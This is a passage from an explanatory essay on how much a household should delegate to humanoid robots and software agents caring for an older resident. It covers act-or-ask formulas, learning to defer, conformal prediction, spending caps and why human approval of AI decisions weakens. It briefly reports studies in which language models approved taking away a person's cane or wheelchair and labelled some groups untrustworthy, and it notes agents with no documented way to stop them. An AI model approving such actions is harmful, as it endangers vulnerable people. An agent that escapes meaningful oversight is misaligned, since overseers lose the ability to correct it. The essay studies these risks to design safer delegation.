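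Figure's robots can correct some of their own mistakes. In one video, a robot failed to grasp the last item on the floor and tried again from another angle (智东西, *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law*, 2026). Infobae mentions that a robot would walk round a whole bed to correct a bad fold. Figure considers this behaviour one of the most important effects of pretraining, but describes it only qualitatively and gives no recovery rate.

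A retry helps only if the robot notices the mistake and can still undo it. It can't undo breaking a bowl, and when it drops the card in the bin, nothing prompts a retry because the movement itself succeeded. A second attempt can also fail for the same reason as the first. If the cameras can't make out the rim of a glass bowl, they may not make it out on the next try either, so the steps can't be assumed to be independent.

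The number of mistakes is therefore a poor measure of danger. Suppose a robot drops one soft toy in every 100 it picks up, and knocks the resident over once in every 100,000 times it passes her. If it passes her 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, the chance of at least one knock in a year is about 7%. Reliability of 99% is plenty for picking up soft toys, but 99.999% is not enough for passing an older woman who might break a hip. The family can cut the yearly chance to about 0.7% without a better robot by having this one work while she is in another room, so that it passes her only twice a day.

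Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that a device strong enough for arduous physical work probably poses a risk to people nearby. Lifting a resident out of the bath would take far more force than picking up slippers, so force limits that make a slipper-fetching robot safe would make a lifting robot useless.

### Judgement about meaning and people

Physical safety concerns what the robot's body does to people and things around it. A physically safe robot can still make a harmful choice, such as gently handing a resident her neighbour's tablets. Figure reports that Helix 02 can extract individual pills. That dexterity is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the robot can judge whether the resident should take a pill after a night of vomiting.

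Researchers test this second kind of competence separately, often without moving a robot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) describes ASIMOV, a benchmark built at Google DeepMind. It tests whether a model can recognise when an action would be undesirable, using scenes based on hospital injury reports and images of real places. The researchers also gave models written principles, called constitutions. With the best of these, the models' answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time. Google DeepMind released an updated version of the benchmark in September 2025 with video and more coverage of rare hazards.

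An 84.3% match is encouraging for questions on which people may disagree, but a robot might face dozens of such questions in a day and could still answer several of them differently from people. Answering a question about a picture is also easier than noticing, during another task, that there is a question to answer.

Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, found more serious failures. They asked several language models whether it was acceptable for a robot to carry out various instructions, and every model approved at least one that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a cane or a wheelchair. Some answers also varied with a person's identity, with models labelling certain groups untrustworthy. A robot that takes a resident's walking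 stick because someone asked it to "clear the hall" could endanger her more than one that drops cups.

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models control a real robot vacuum. The robot had simple, ready-made movement commands, so that the result would depend mainly on the model doing the planning. The job was to deliver butter to someone in an office, which included working out which package probably held the butter, noticing that the person had moved, and waiting for confirmation that they had picked it up. The best model scored 40%, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. The models did worst at planning routes in several stages and at social understanding.

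All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since then. The Hundt study also included some small and fairly old models. A current model might well refuse to take the stick, so the results are more useful as a list of things to test than as a judgment of the robots of late 2026.

A better model would solve only part of the problem with the card. It could read the message, notice the date and infer that the card might be precious. But the resident may also have kept a bus ticket from her honeymoon, which would look like litter to any stranger. Only she knows why it matters, and she may never have thought to mention it. Putting every paper in a tray keeps both items safe, however capable the planner is.

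### Reasons for optimism

Household robots have recently become much better at handling unfamiliar homes. Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of Figure's previous model with half as much task-specific data, even though Figure had trained the older model in the place where it was tested. Figure also trained models on increasing amounts of Index data, over an eightfold range, and Infobae reports that their errors in predicting actions fell predictably. Better predictions do not guarantee that robots will finish more chores, but they are a reason to expect progress from more data.

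General-purpose models may also improve the planner. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, which was not designed for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Hardware is getting cheaper too, and the average price of humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind. Three years ago, he would have said that robots would probably not be part of daily life in his lifetime, but he now expects them in five to ten years.

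A household robot can also be useful well before it is nearly perfect. Speed matters little, as Rivière and Denain point out, because a robot that spends half an hour folding laundry still saves its owner the work. A robot that clears 12 of 14 things from the resident's floor has removed most of what she might trip over, even though 12 toys out of 14 would be a complete failure under Figure's scoring. That help is worth having if she would otherwise have to bend down for them herself.

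The doubts are mainly about how far these results carry over to a home like hers. Over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or companies gathering training data, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in Hindustan Times. The same article says acrobatic videos are poor evidence because a robot can rehearse a routine in simulation and then perform it without seeing its surroundings, which works until an unexpected kerb or a small child gets in the way. HuffPost reports that Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told ABC News the technology was not yet ready for complete cleaning jobs in real homes.

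Evidence about older people is even thinner. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in later life, which reported benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered emotional support, communication and health management as well as physical help, so the review does not show that a humanoid that tidies would provide these benefits. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that 1X hopes to help elderly people eventually but is still working on such uses.

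### Which choices the evidence supports

The resident cannot yet buy the robot from Figure's trial. The first group in the table therefore assumes a robot that performs about as well as that one, has fixed limits on force and speed, and has shown in her home that it can do the task. The groupings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Household choice | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which to pick up slippers, clothes and cushions, and how to grip them | Delegate now, while she is in another room | Robots have done similar work in unfamiliar homes, and a dropped slipper does no harm |
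| How to fold towels or make an empty bed | Delegate now, while she is in another room | She can see the result, and a bad fold is easy to redo |
| Which shelf a clean cup goes on | Delegate now | A wrong shelf costs her a moment's search |
| How to carry cups and glasses across the kitchen | Only with a person available | Breakages are irreversible, and she may step on the pieces |
| Whether a paper might matter | Only with a person available: the robot moves papers to a tray and she sorts them | The robot does not know what each one means to her |
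| How to clean the bath or take out the rubbish | Only with a person available | Tau uses an operator to scrub baths, and robots have shown only parts of the rubbish task |
| What to throw away without asking | Not yet | A completed mistake looks like a success |
| How to cook on a hot hob | Not yet | Robots have shown only fragments of the task, and a mistake could start a fire |
| Whether she should take a tablet | Not yet | Handling pills well is no evidence of medical judgement |
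| How to lift or steady her | Not yet | The necessary force could injure her, and tidying trials do not test it |
| Whether to withhold her stick, for safety or because someone asks | Not yet | Language models have approved taking mobility aids, and the choice affects her independence |

The person available does not always have to stand beside the robot. For the papers, the resident can sort the tray after tea. For the glasses, someone needs to be close enough to stop the robot and sweep the floor, and a remote operator could only stop it. Calling an ambulance when the resident does not respond remains an exception to the general caution. It requires little judgement from the robot, since a simple rule can start the call after a question goes unanswered.

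The family can move some chores into the first group by changing the instruction. "Tidy the living room" requires the robot to judge what everything is worth. "Put whatever is on the floor into the basket, leave the glasses alone and throw nothing away" is much closer to the task that Figure tested. If the card slips onto the rug and the robot puts it in the basket, the resident can take it out.

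## Setting the point at which the machine must ask

The resident can sort a tray of papers in a few minutes, but the same arrangement would not suit the software agent, which handles about 600 payment requests a year, nearly all of them ordinary. The agent would save her little work if it asked about every request, but it would sooner or later pay a fraudster if it never asked. It needs a rule for deciding which requests to send to her and which to settle itself.

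### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

The rule depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the machine is wrong in this case.
- C is the cost of a wrong action, which depends mainly on its severity and reversibility.
- h is the cost of interrupting a person.
- q is the chance that the person, once asked, makes the same mistake.

If the machine acts, the average cost is p × C. If it asks, the interruption costs h for certain and the person may still get it wrong, so the average cost is h + q × C. Acting is cheaper when

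p × C < h + q × C.

Dividing both sides by C gives

p < q + h/C.

Suppose an interruption costs the resident 50p in time and annoyance. The table shows the highest chance of error at which the machine should still act.

| Possible mistake | C | Limit on p if she never errs | Limit on p if she errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the wrong thing | £5 | 10% | 12% |
| A wrong payment under the electricity cap | £150 | 0.33% | 2.33% |
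| A large wrong payment | £1,000 | 0.05% | 2.05% |

The robot can go ahead with a cleaning job even if it has nearly a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the resident never makes mistakes, the agent must be 99.95% sure before it sends £1,000. If she errs 2% of the time, the chance of error it can accept for that payment is about 40 times higher, and almost all of it comes from her own error rate. For expensive decisions, estimating her error rate well therefore matters much more than putting the right price on her time. A family that underestimates her judgement will give the agent far too much freedom.

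Being able to ask also changes how the agent should handle the message from the supposed grandson. When it could only pay or refuse, it was right to pay unless the chance of fraud was above 20%, assuming that a fraud would cost £2,000 and that turning away the real grandson would do £500 of harm. Now suppose that asking her costs 50p and that she always answers correctly. Paying is cheaper than asking only if the chance of fraud is below 0.025%, because 0.025% of £2,000 is 50p. Refusing is cheaper than asking only if the chance is above 99.9%. The agent should ask whenever the chance is between those two figures, which in practice means for nearly every such message.

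### From the reject option to learning to defer

Engineers worked out a simpler version of this rule for pattern recognition, in which a program assigns each input to a class, such as a letter of the alphabet. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting an input instead of classifying it, which became known as the reject option, and showed how error and rejection rates are related. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the rule. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the program should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. This is the formula above with q set to zero.

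*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule, in which some mistakes can be worse than others. The program finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and gives it if that loss is below the loss from declining to answer. Suppose the software agent is about to pay a bill. It estimates a 1% chance that it is paying the bill twice, which would take £5 of effort to put right, and a 0.01% chance that it is sending £1,000 to a fraudster. The expected loss from paying is 5p + 10p = 15p, which is less than the 50p cost of a question, so the agent should pay without asking.

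The reject option assigns a fixed penalty to passing a case on, no matter who receives it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out that a rejected case still needs a decision, and that the person who makes it is better at some cases than others. They imagine a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at those cases, the program should decide them itself despite its doubts. They called their approach learning to defer, and proved that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. They tested it with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent. Those tests show that a program can adapt to such patterns, but not how well it would work with real doctors.

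Mozannar and Sontag proved that when all errors are equally bad and asking has no downside, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. They also allow for a penalty for asking, which produces the h/C term. They explain why it can be a mistake to train the machine first and add the rule for deferring later. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on all the cases handles neither group well, but one trained to leave the larger group to the expert can be fitted to the smaller one alone. The household could divide the work similarly. The resident recognises her friends instantly, so the agent doesn't have to become good at that, and its developer would do better to improve how it compares invoices.

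The later *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) allows for several experts, each with their own costs. For the household, this means deciding whom to ask as well as whether to ask. Suppose a question costs the resident 50p and she errs 5% of the time, while interrupting her daughter at work costs £2 and the daughter errs 1% of the time. If a mistake would cost £5, asking the resident costs 75p on average, including the cost of her errors, and asking the daughter costs £2.05. For a £1,000 mistake, the figures are £50.50 and £12. The daughter is the better person to ask when a mistake would cost more than £37.50, provided the resident is happy for her to see the question.

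### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares averages, so it treats a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing £1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 50p. Suppose all 600 requests in a year were for £1,000 and each had a 0.05% chance of being wrong. Paying them all would cost £300 a year on average, the same as 600 interruptions at 50p each, but there would be about a 26% chance of at least one wrong payment. A bank with a million customers can treat those two costs as equal, but for someone living on a pension, losing £1,000 at once may be much worse than 2,000 small interruptions, and C should reflect that.

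The formula also produces strange results when a loss is irreversible and too large to put a figure on. As C grows, h/C shrinks towards zero and the limit on p approaches q, so the decision goes to whichever of the two errs less, however small the difference. If the robot forgot a pan on a hot hob 1.9% of the time and the resident forgot it 2% of the time, the robot would cook under this formula. Nobody should accept either error rate when the result could be a fatal fire. The sensible response is to buy a hob that switches itself off, but the formula compares only the robot and the resident.

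C must also include harm to other people. If the agent forwards a friend's message about her cancer to the whole family, the resident loses nothing, but the friend may be very upset. Asking the resident first does not fully solve this, because she may agree to something her friend would refuse. When a mistake would mainly harm someone outside the household, the family should forbid the action or have the agent ask the person affected.

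Sometimes waiting for an answer does more harm than a wrong action would, as with the ambulance call. The harm from the delay counts towards h. When h is greater than C, h/C is above 100%, so the machine should act however unsure it is.

People may also make more errors if the machine asks so often that they stop reading before they answer. A case that is hard for the machine may be hard for the person too, so her accuracy over all cases is a poor guide to her accuracy on the ones the machine refers to her. The resident may be right about 98% of ordinary requests but be taken in by one convincing fraud in five. The agent could reduce that risk by suggesting a check that doesn't depend on her judgement of the message, such as ringing her grandson on his old number.

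### Why the machine's chance of error is hard to know

The family can estimate C, h and q roughly, but the formula also needs p for each new case, and the obvious source is the machine itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a developer can compare the probabilities it gives to different answers. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 99% probability are right about 99% of the time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) warn in *Robots That Ask For Help* that language models can confidently produce plausible but false answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a lower error rate does not in itself make their probabilities accurate.

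The most expensive decisions need the most accurate calibration. If the agent reports 99.95% confidence in a payment but is right 99% of the time, it is wrong 20 times as often as the £1,000 limit allows. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in daily use, and measuring it would take thousands of trials.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. The software agent could use a low threshold for invoices from known suppliers, where its confidence has proved accurate, and a higher one for personal requests.

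A machine can be wrong for two reasons, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, the available facts don't settle the answer. A request for £60 "for the usual" could come from the resident's gardener or from someone who has guessed that she has one. More training data may not help, because the fact that would settle it is missing. A novel case is very different from anything in the training data, such as a new kind of scam, an unusual but honest request or the result of a broken sensor.

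A model often divides its confidence between two answers when a case is ambiguous, so the ambiguity shows in its output. Novelty may not show there, since a model can give a confident answer about something unlike anything it was trained on. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that checks each input before it reaches the model and holds back any that are too unfamiliar. Such a filter works with any model, and people can see why it stopped a case, but it doesn't take into account where the model tends to go wrong.

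In the household, the filter can be a fixed rule that needs no estimate of p, such as "If this account has never received money from her before, ask." The rule will delay some honest requests, like the first bill from a new plumber, but a fraudster can't get past it just by writing a convincing message.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, developed KnowNo, a method that works even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off by comparing a model's past confidence with the right answers. In their opening example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

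The method has two stages. The first happens once, before anyone uses the robot:

1. Collect examples of the robot's work, each with an instruction and a description of the scene. The study used 400.
2. For each example, have a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and add E for "an option not listed here".
3. Have a person mark the right option.
4. Record the probability that the model gave to the right option, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model gave little weight to the right option.
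5. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose a cut-off according to the success rate wanted. For 85% success with 400 examples, the basic method takes the 341st score, because 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up.

Suppose the 341st score is 0.80. In the second stage, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.30, both options stay and the robot asks which one the person means. If the instruction mentions the plastic bowl and the model gives that option 0.93, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

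The options are single letters because a language model tends to give a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, even if both describe equally good actions. Comparing the probabilities of single letters removes this effect of length.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If a new case comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions among them. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. When it does, the robot keeps the right option and either acts on it or offers it to the person as a choice. The researchers made the cut-off a little stricter to allow for an unlucky set of examples, so there is a 99% chance that the examples produce a cut-off that meets the target.

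This argument holds even if the model is poor, but the robot then keeps more options and asks more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, it was biased towards options D and E. KnowNo still met its 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

A job with several steps is harder because each action changes what the robot faces next, so the cases are no longer independent. The researchers solved this by treating a whole sequence as one example and using the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in it. The guarantee then covers the complete plan.

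The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, some of which the robot had not been told. The simpler method adds options until their combined probability passes a fixed level, which the researchers tuned to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation. Each method had 50 trials.

| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
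|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, with a 75% target | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler method to achieve this. But it still asked something in 92% of the trials, each with only three items. If a robot asked that often in the resident's home, she might prefer to put things away herself. It might ask less there, though, because the researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose.

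Someone has to choose the success rate that the method guarantees, and that choice depends on the costs C and h. A target of 85% might be enough for sorting toy food, but the limit for a £1,000 payment implies 99.95%. With 400 examples, the strictest target the method can meet without keeping every option and asking every time is 400/401, or about 99.75%. The payment target would need at least 1,999 examples. Labelling 400 single-step cases took about an hour and a half, so labelling 1,999 would take a full working day. Finding that many payment requests that resemble the ones the agent will receive would be harder.

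The guarantee holds only if the 400 examples come from the same mix of situations as the new cases. A family that collected its examples in spring would have none with Christmas presents on the floor, and fraudsters change their messages because people learn to recognise the old ones. When conditions change, the robot keeps using the old cut-off, and nothing warns the family that the guarantee no longer holds.

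Even when the cases match, the guarantee is an average over all of them, like any overall success rate, so the agent can meet it and still mishandle rare frauds. The family could calibrate the agent separately on suspicious requests, but they would need many examples.

KnowNo also relies on correct answers from the person, an accurate description of the scene and a robot that can carry out the chosen step. Asking for help with a plan doesn't prevent the robot from failing to carry it out. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

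### Delegation envelopes

KnowNo applies one success rate to every case, although a household would want more certainty about a payment than about a cushion. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, let the required confidence rise with the stakes. They define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope if it meets four conditions:

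- It is what the person asked for.
- It rests on acceptable evidence, such as a current document.
- The agent uses a permitted method.
- The agent has the authority to do it.

An agent often can't be certain that all four conditions hold, so the envelope includes an action when the probability that they do is at least α(R), where R is the action's severity and α never falls as R rises. Armesto and Kolb leave the shape of α open, but the act-or-ask formula suggests one. If p is the chance that at least one condition fails, the machine should act when its confidence, 1 − p, is above 1 − q − h/C. If an interruption costs £0.50 (h) and the person never errs (q = 0), the required confidence is 90% when a mistake costs £5 (C) and 99.95% when it costs £1,000.

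All four conditions must hold at once. If each holds with 99% probability and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 96% (0.99⁴). Reaching 99.95% overall would require about 99.99% on each. A language model's judgement is unlikely to be that dependable, so it makes sense to settle as many conditions as possible with fixed rules. For example, ordinary software can check that the payee is on an approved list, that the account number has not changed and that the amount is under the cap. The agent then only has to judge what the letter means and whether it is genuine.

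Their main example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It can act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits, it may reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It has to ask when the increase is close to the limit, and it may not change an international trip without approval. Reserving the fare is useful because it holds the price while a person decides and is easy to cancel if it was a mistake. The resident's agent could similarly schedule a payment for the next day and tell her how to cancel it.

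Armesto and Kolb also propose ways to measure whether the boundary is in the right place. Escalation precision is the share of the agent's questions in which the person changed the outcome or the rules required approval. Escalation recall is the share of cases needing a person in which the agent asked before acting. Suppose the resident's agent asks 40 questions in a month and 10 of them count toward precision. Its precision is 25%, and the other 30 questions were unnecessary. If 12 cases needed her that month and the agent asked about only those 10, its recall is 83%, and the two it missed may matter more than the 30 unnecessary questions. The family can calculate precision from the agent's log, but they can find the missed cases only by checking some of what it did without asking.

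The paper reports no experiment. Both authors are executives at a software company that builds agent systems, and they use two of those systems as illustrations. The idea of an envelope doesn't depend on their evidence, since companies have long given employees spending limits. It is still untested whether an agent can estimate the four probabilities well enough for a sliding threshold to beat a short list of fixed limits. For a household, the fixed limits are the better starting point because the daughter can read them.

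### A machine that knows more but aims slightly off

So far, the machine has aimed to do what the resident wants and has sometimes failed. But even a well-informed machine can consistently aim at something slightly different from what she wants. An agent that does the weekly shopping may have exact information about what is in the fridge and on offer, but still buy slightly more than the resident needs.

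*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines such leanings in language models that advise on business decisions. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment, the training that shapes a model's behaviour according to its maker's values. In 20 either-or scenarios, alignment made the model much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. In ranking tasks, alignment changed which groups the model put first, such as customers or employees, but did not make it neutral. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, though Park could not examine them before alignment. Some of this rigidity is deliberate, because it also makes a model harder to talk into something harmful. The results concern company decisions and are only weak evidence about grocery shopping, but they show that a model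 can come with a leaning that better instructions from the customer will not fully remove.

Bengt Holmström developed an economic model of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, for a manager and a better-informed subordinate. In a simple version, the right choice is a number θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the machine has access to θ. The loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and θ, so large errors count much more than small ones. The machine always aims for θ + 0.1.

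If the person keeps the decision, their best choice without the machine's information is the midpoint, 0.5. The average squared distance from it is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Under full delegation, the biased machine chooses θ + 0.1 every time, so the loss is always 0.1² = 0.010. This is about one-eighth of the loss from deciding without the machine's information.

**Delegating with a cap of 0.9.** The machine still chooses θ + 0.1 when θ is below 0.8, which happens 80% of the time and contributes 0.8 × 0.010 = 0.0080 to the average loss. When θ is above 0.8, the cap holds the choice at 0.9. The true value is then somewhere between 0.8 and 1, so 0.9 is sometimes too high and sometimes too low but right on average. This part contributes

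∫ (0.9 − θ)² dθ, from 0.8 to 1, = 2 × 0.1³/3 ≈ 0.0007.

The total is about 0.0087, which is 13% less than under full delegation.

The best cap is below the highest possible value by exactly the size of the bias. With a bias b and a cap k, the average loss is b²(k − b) + [b³ + (1 − k)³]/3. Its slope with respect to k is b² − (1 − k)², which is zero when k = 1 − b. With that cap, the loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

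| Bias | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap | Keeping the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.083 |

A cap adds little when the bias is small but a lot when it is large. Compared with keeping the decision, full delegation is worse at a bias of 0.3, while capped delegation is still clearly better.

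The person could instead ask the machine for advice and make the decision herself. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a manager does better to delegate than to take advice, unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. This is because a biased adviser exaggerates, and a manager who knows this discounts the advice. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can credibly report only whether θ is above or below 0.3. The manager then chooses 0.65 or 0.15, and the average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss under full delegation. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the manager worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

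These two results depend on an expert who plans around the manager's response, which a software agent may not do. If it adds 10% to every shopping list whatever the resident does, she can take its advice and remove the extra, which works better than either delegation or a cap. The results would apply better to an agent that had learned which proposals people approve and adjusted its proposals accordingly. Dessein's finding is therefore a weak argument against letting the resident reject a payment, especially as her veto also protects her against errors and fraud, which his model leaves out.

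The cap can be written as a spending limit. Suppose the right amount for the resident's weekly shopping is anywhere from £40 to £140, depending on visitors and what has run out, and without a limit the agent always spends £10 too much. Each 0.1 in the model is then worth £10, so the best cap is £130. If she fixed the budget at £90 every week, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be about £29. Under full delegation it is £10, and with the cap it is about £9.30.

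The 70p saving is small, and the cap is more valuable as protection against risks outside the model, such as a fraudster taking control of the agent or the agent misreading a price. In either case, a weekly cap limits the loss to £130, which lowers C in the act-or-ask formula. If an interruption costs 50p and the person never errs, the agent can act without asking when its chance of error is below 0.38%, compared with 0.05% if a mistake could lose £1,000.

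The agent in the economists' model has to stop at the cap, but the household agent can ask to exceed it. It would ask to spend more than £130 in about one week in five, or roughly ten times a year. The resident can approve the extra money when her family is visiting, but she should check the list first because the agent's request will still be £10 too high.

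## Giving people a supervising role that works

When the software agent asks to spend more than £130 on the week's shopping, the question protects the resident only if she reads the list. If she presses "yes" out of habit, the question interrupts her and nobody checks the purchases. How well she supervises depends partly on her and partly on the job the designer has left her.

### Five roles for the person

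Engineers began sorting these jobs into levels when they built remote-controlled machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation for underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. Around the middle of the scale, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person objects in time. At level 10 it acts without consulting anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later applied a ten-level scale to automation in general and warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

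*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels, each named after the user's role. Suppose a heating engineer repairs the resident's boiler and sends her an invoice for £180.

| Level | Her role | What happens to the invoice | How she can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She checks it and pays through her bank's app. The agent looks up the account number when she asks. | She controls every step |
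| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a list of steps and they divide them. It compares the invoice with the quote while she checks that the boiler works. | She can edit the plan or take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the job but asks for her views. Is she happy with the repair, and when would she like to pay? | She can comment and ask for changes, but may not be able to take over |
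| 4 | Approver | The agent checks the invoice, chooses Friday and asks her to confirm the payment. | She can refuse, and she helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays, and she can read about it in a log. | She can only switch the whole agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what the agent asks her. At level 3 it asks an open question, and her answer shapes the work. At level 4 it has already made a choice and asks her to approve or reject it. The usual electricity bill also belongs at level 4, since the agent pays it without asking if it is under the cap and has to ask if it is above.

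Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capabilities. In their example, the model, its tools, the computer it runs on and the user's request stay the same at all five levels. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a much weaker one run unsupervised on a simple, narrow task, as the pill dispenser does. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day without supervision and do little harm.

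*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to describe 30 agents available at the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, which also acts on websites for its user, ran on its own once started. HubSpot's business agents asked for approval by default, but could run without it when an event such as a change in the data triggered them. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them.

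The separation has limits. An approver relies on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. The level also describes how the agent was meant to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. They point out that an agent that can earn money after a simple click of approval carries similar risks to one that needs no click.

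### Why supervision weakens as machines improve

Suppose someone reviews 60 of an agent's requests a day. If the agent is wrong once in 20 requests, she sees three mistakes a day and has good reason to keep looking. If a better model is wrong once in 1,000, she sees one about every 17 days. On the other days, she would have gotten the same result by approving everything unread.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they couldn't automate. Often the remaining task is to watch for rare faults. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write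 down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can watch for faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

Even an alert supervisor would have trouble judging the computer's decisions. Bainbridge asked how a person can tell which decisions to reject if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people. The supervisor can't repeat the computer's calculations at the same speed, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The software agent may have searched four years of emails before it displays "Pay £180 to this account?", but the resident sees only the question.

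People also need time to understand a situation before they can take over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The daughter has no time to prepare when a payment request arrives during a meeting, so a useful request would include the invoice, the quote and the account number used last time. People lose skills they don't use, which makes taking over even harder.

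Paid, trained staff had these problems. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) similarly described a growing number of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. A relative who supervises an agent in her spare time has the same sort of job with less training.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. The resident may miss a wrong payment on her bank statement because the agent didn't flag it, or she may approve a new account number while holding a letter that shows the old one. More careful people make both mistakes less often, but the bias is hard to train away because trusting a machine that is usually right is a sensible habit.

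An economic model explains why approval can be empty even when nobody is careless. In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and her subordinate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she chooses. If only the subordinate is informed, she does best to accept his proposal, as long as their interests are close enough. He therefore has real authority in a share of cases equal to

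(1 − E) × e.

If the resident looks into one request in ten (E = 0.1) and the agent always has a proposal (e = 1), the agent has real authority over 90% of the payments, even though she approved all of them. The bank in the SCHUFA case was in much the same position when it relied on the agency's score. The model may also explain why telling people to be more careful achieves little, since the resident can look into a larger share of requests only if each takes less effort or there are fewer of them. Approving a proposal without looking into it is reasonable only while the agent's aims are close to hers, which may stop being true if a fraudulent message misleads it.

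### What experiments show about people and AI together

People and machines working together might catch each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this hope in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

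People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply directly to the approver's role.

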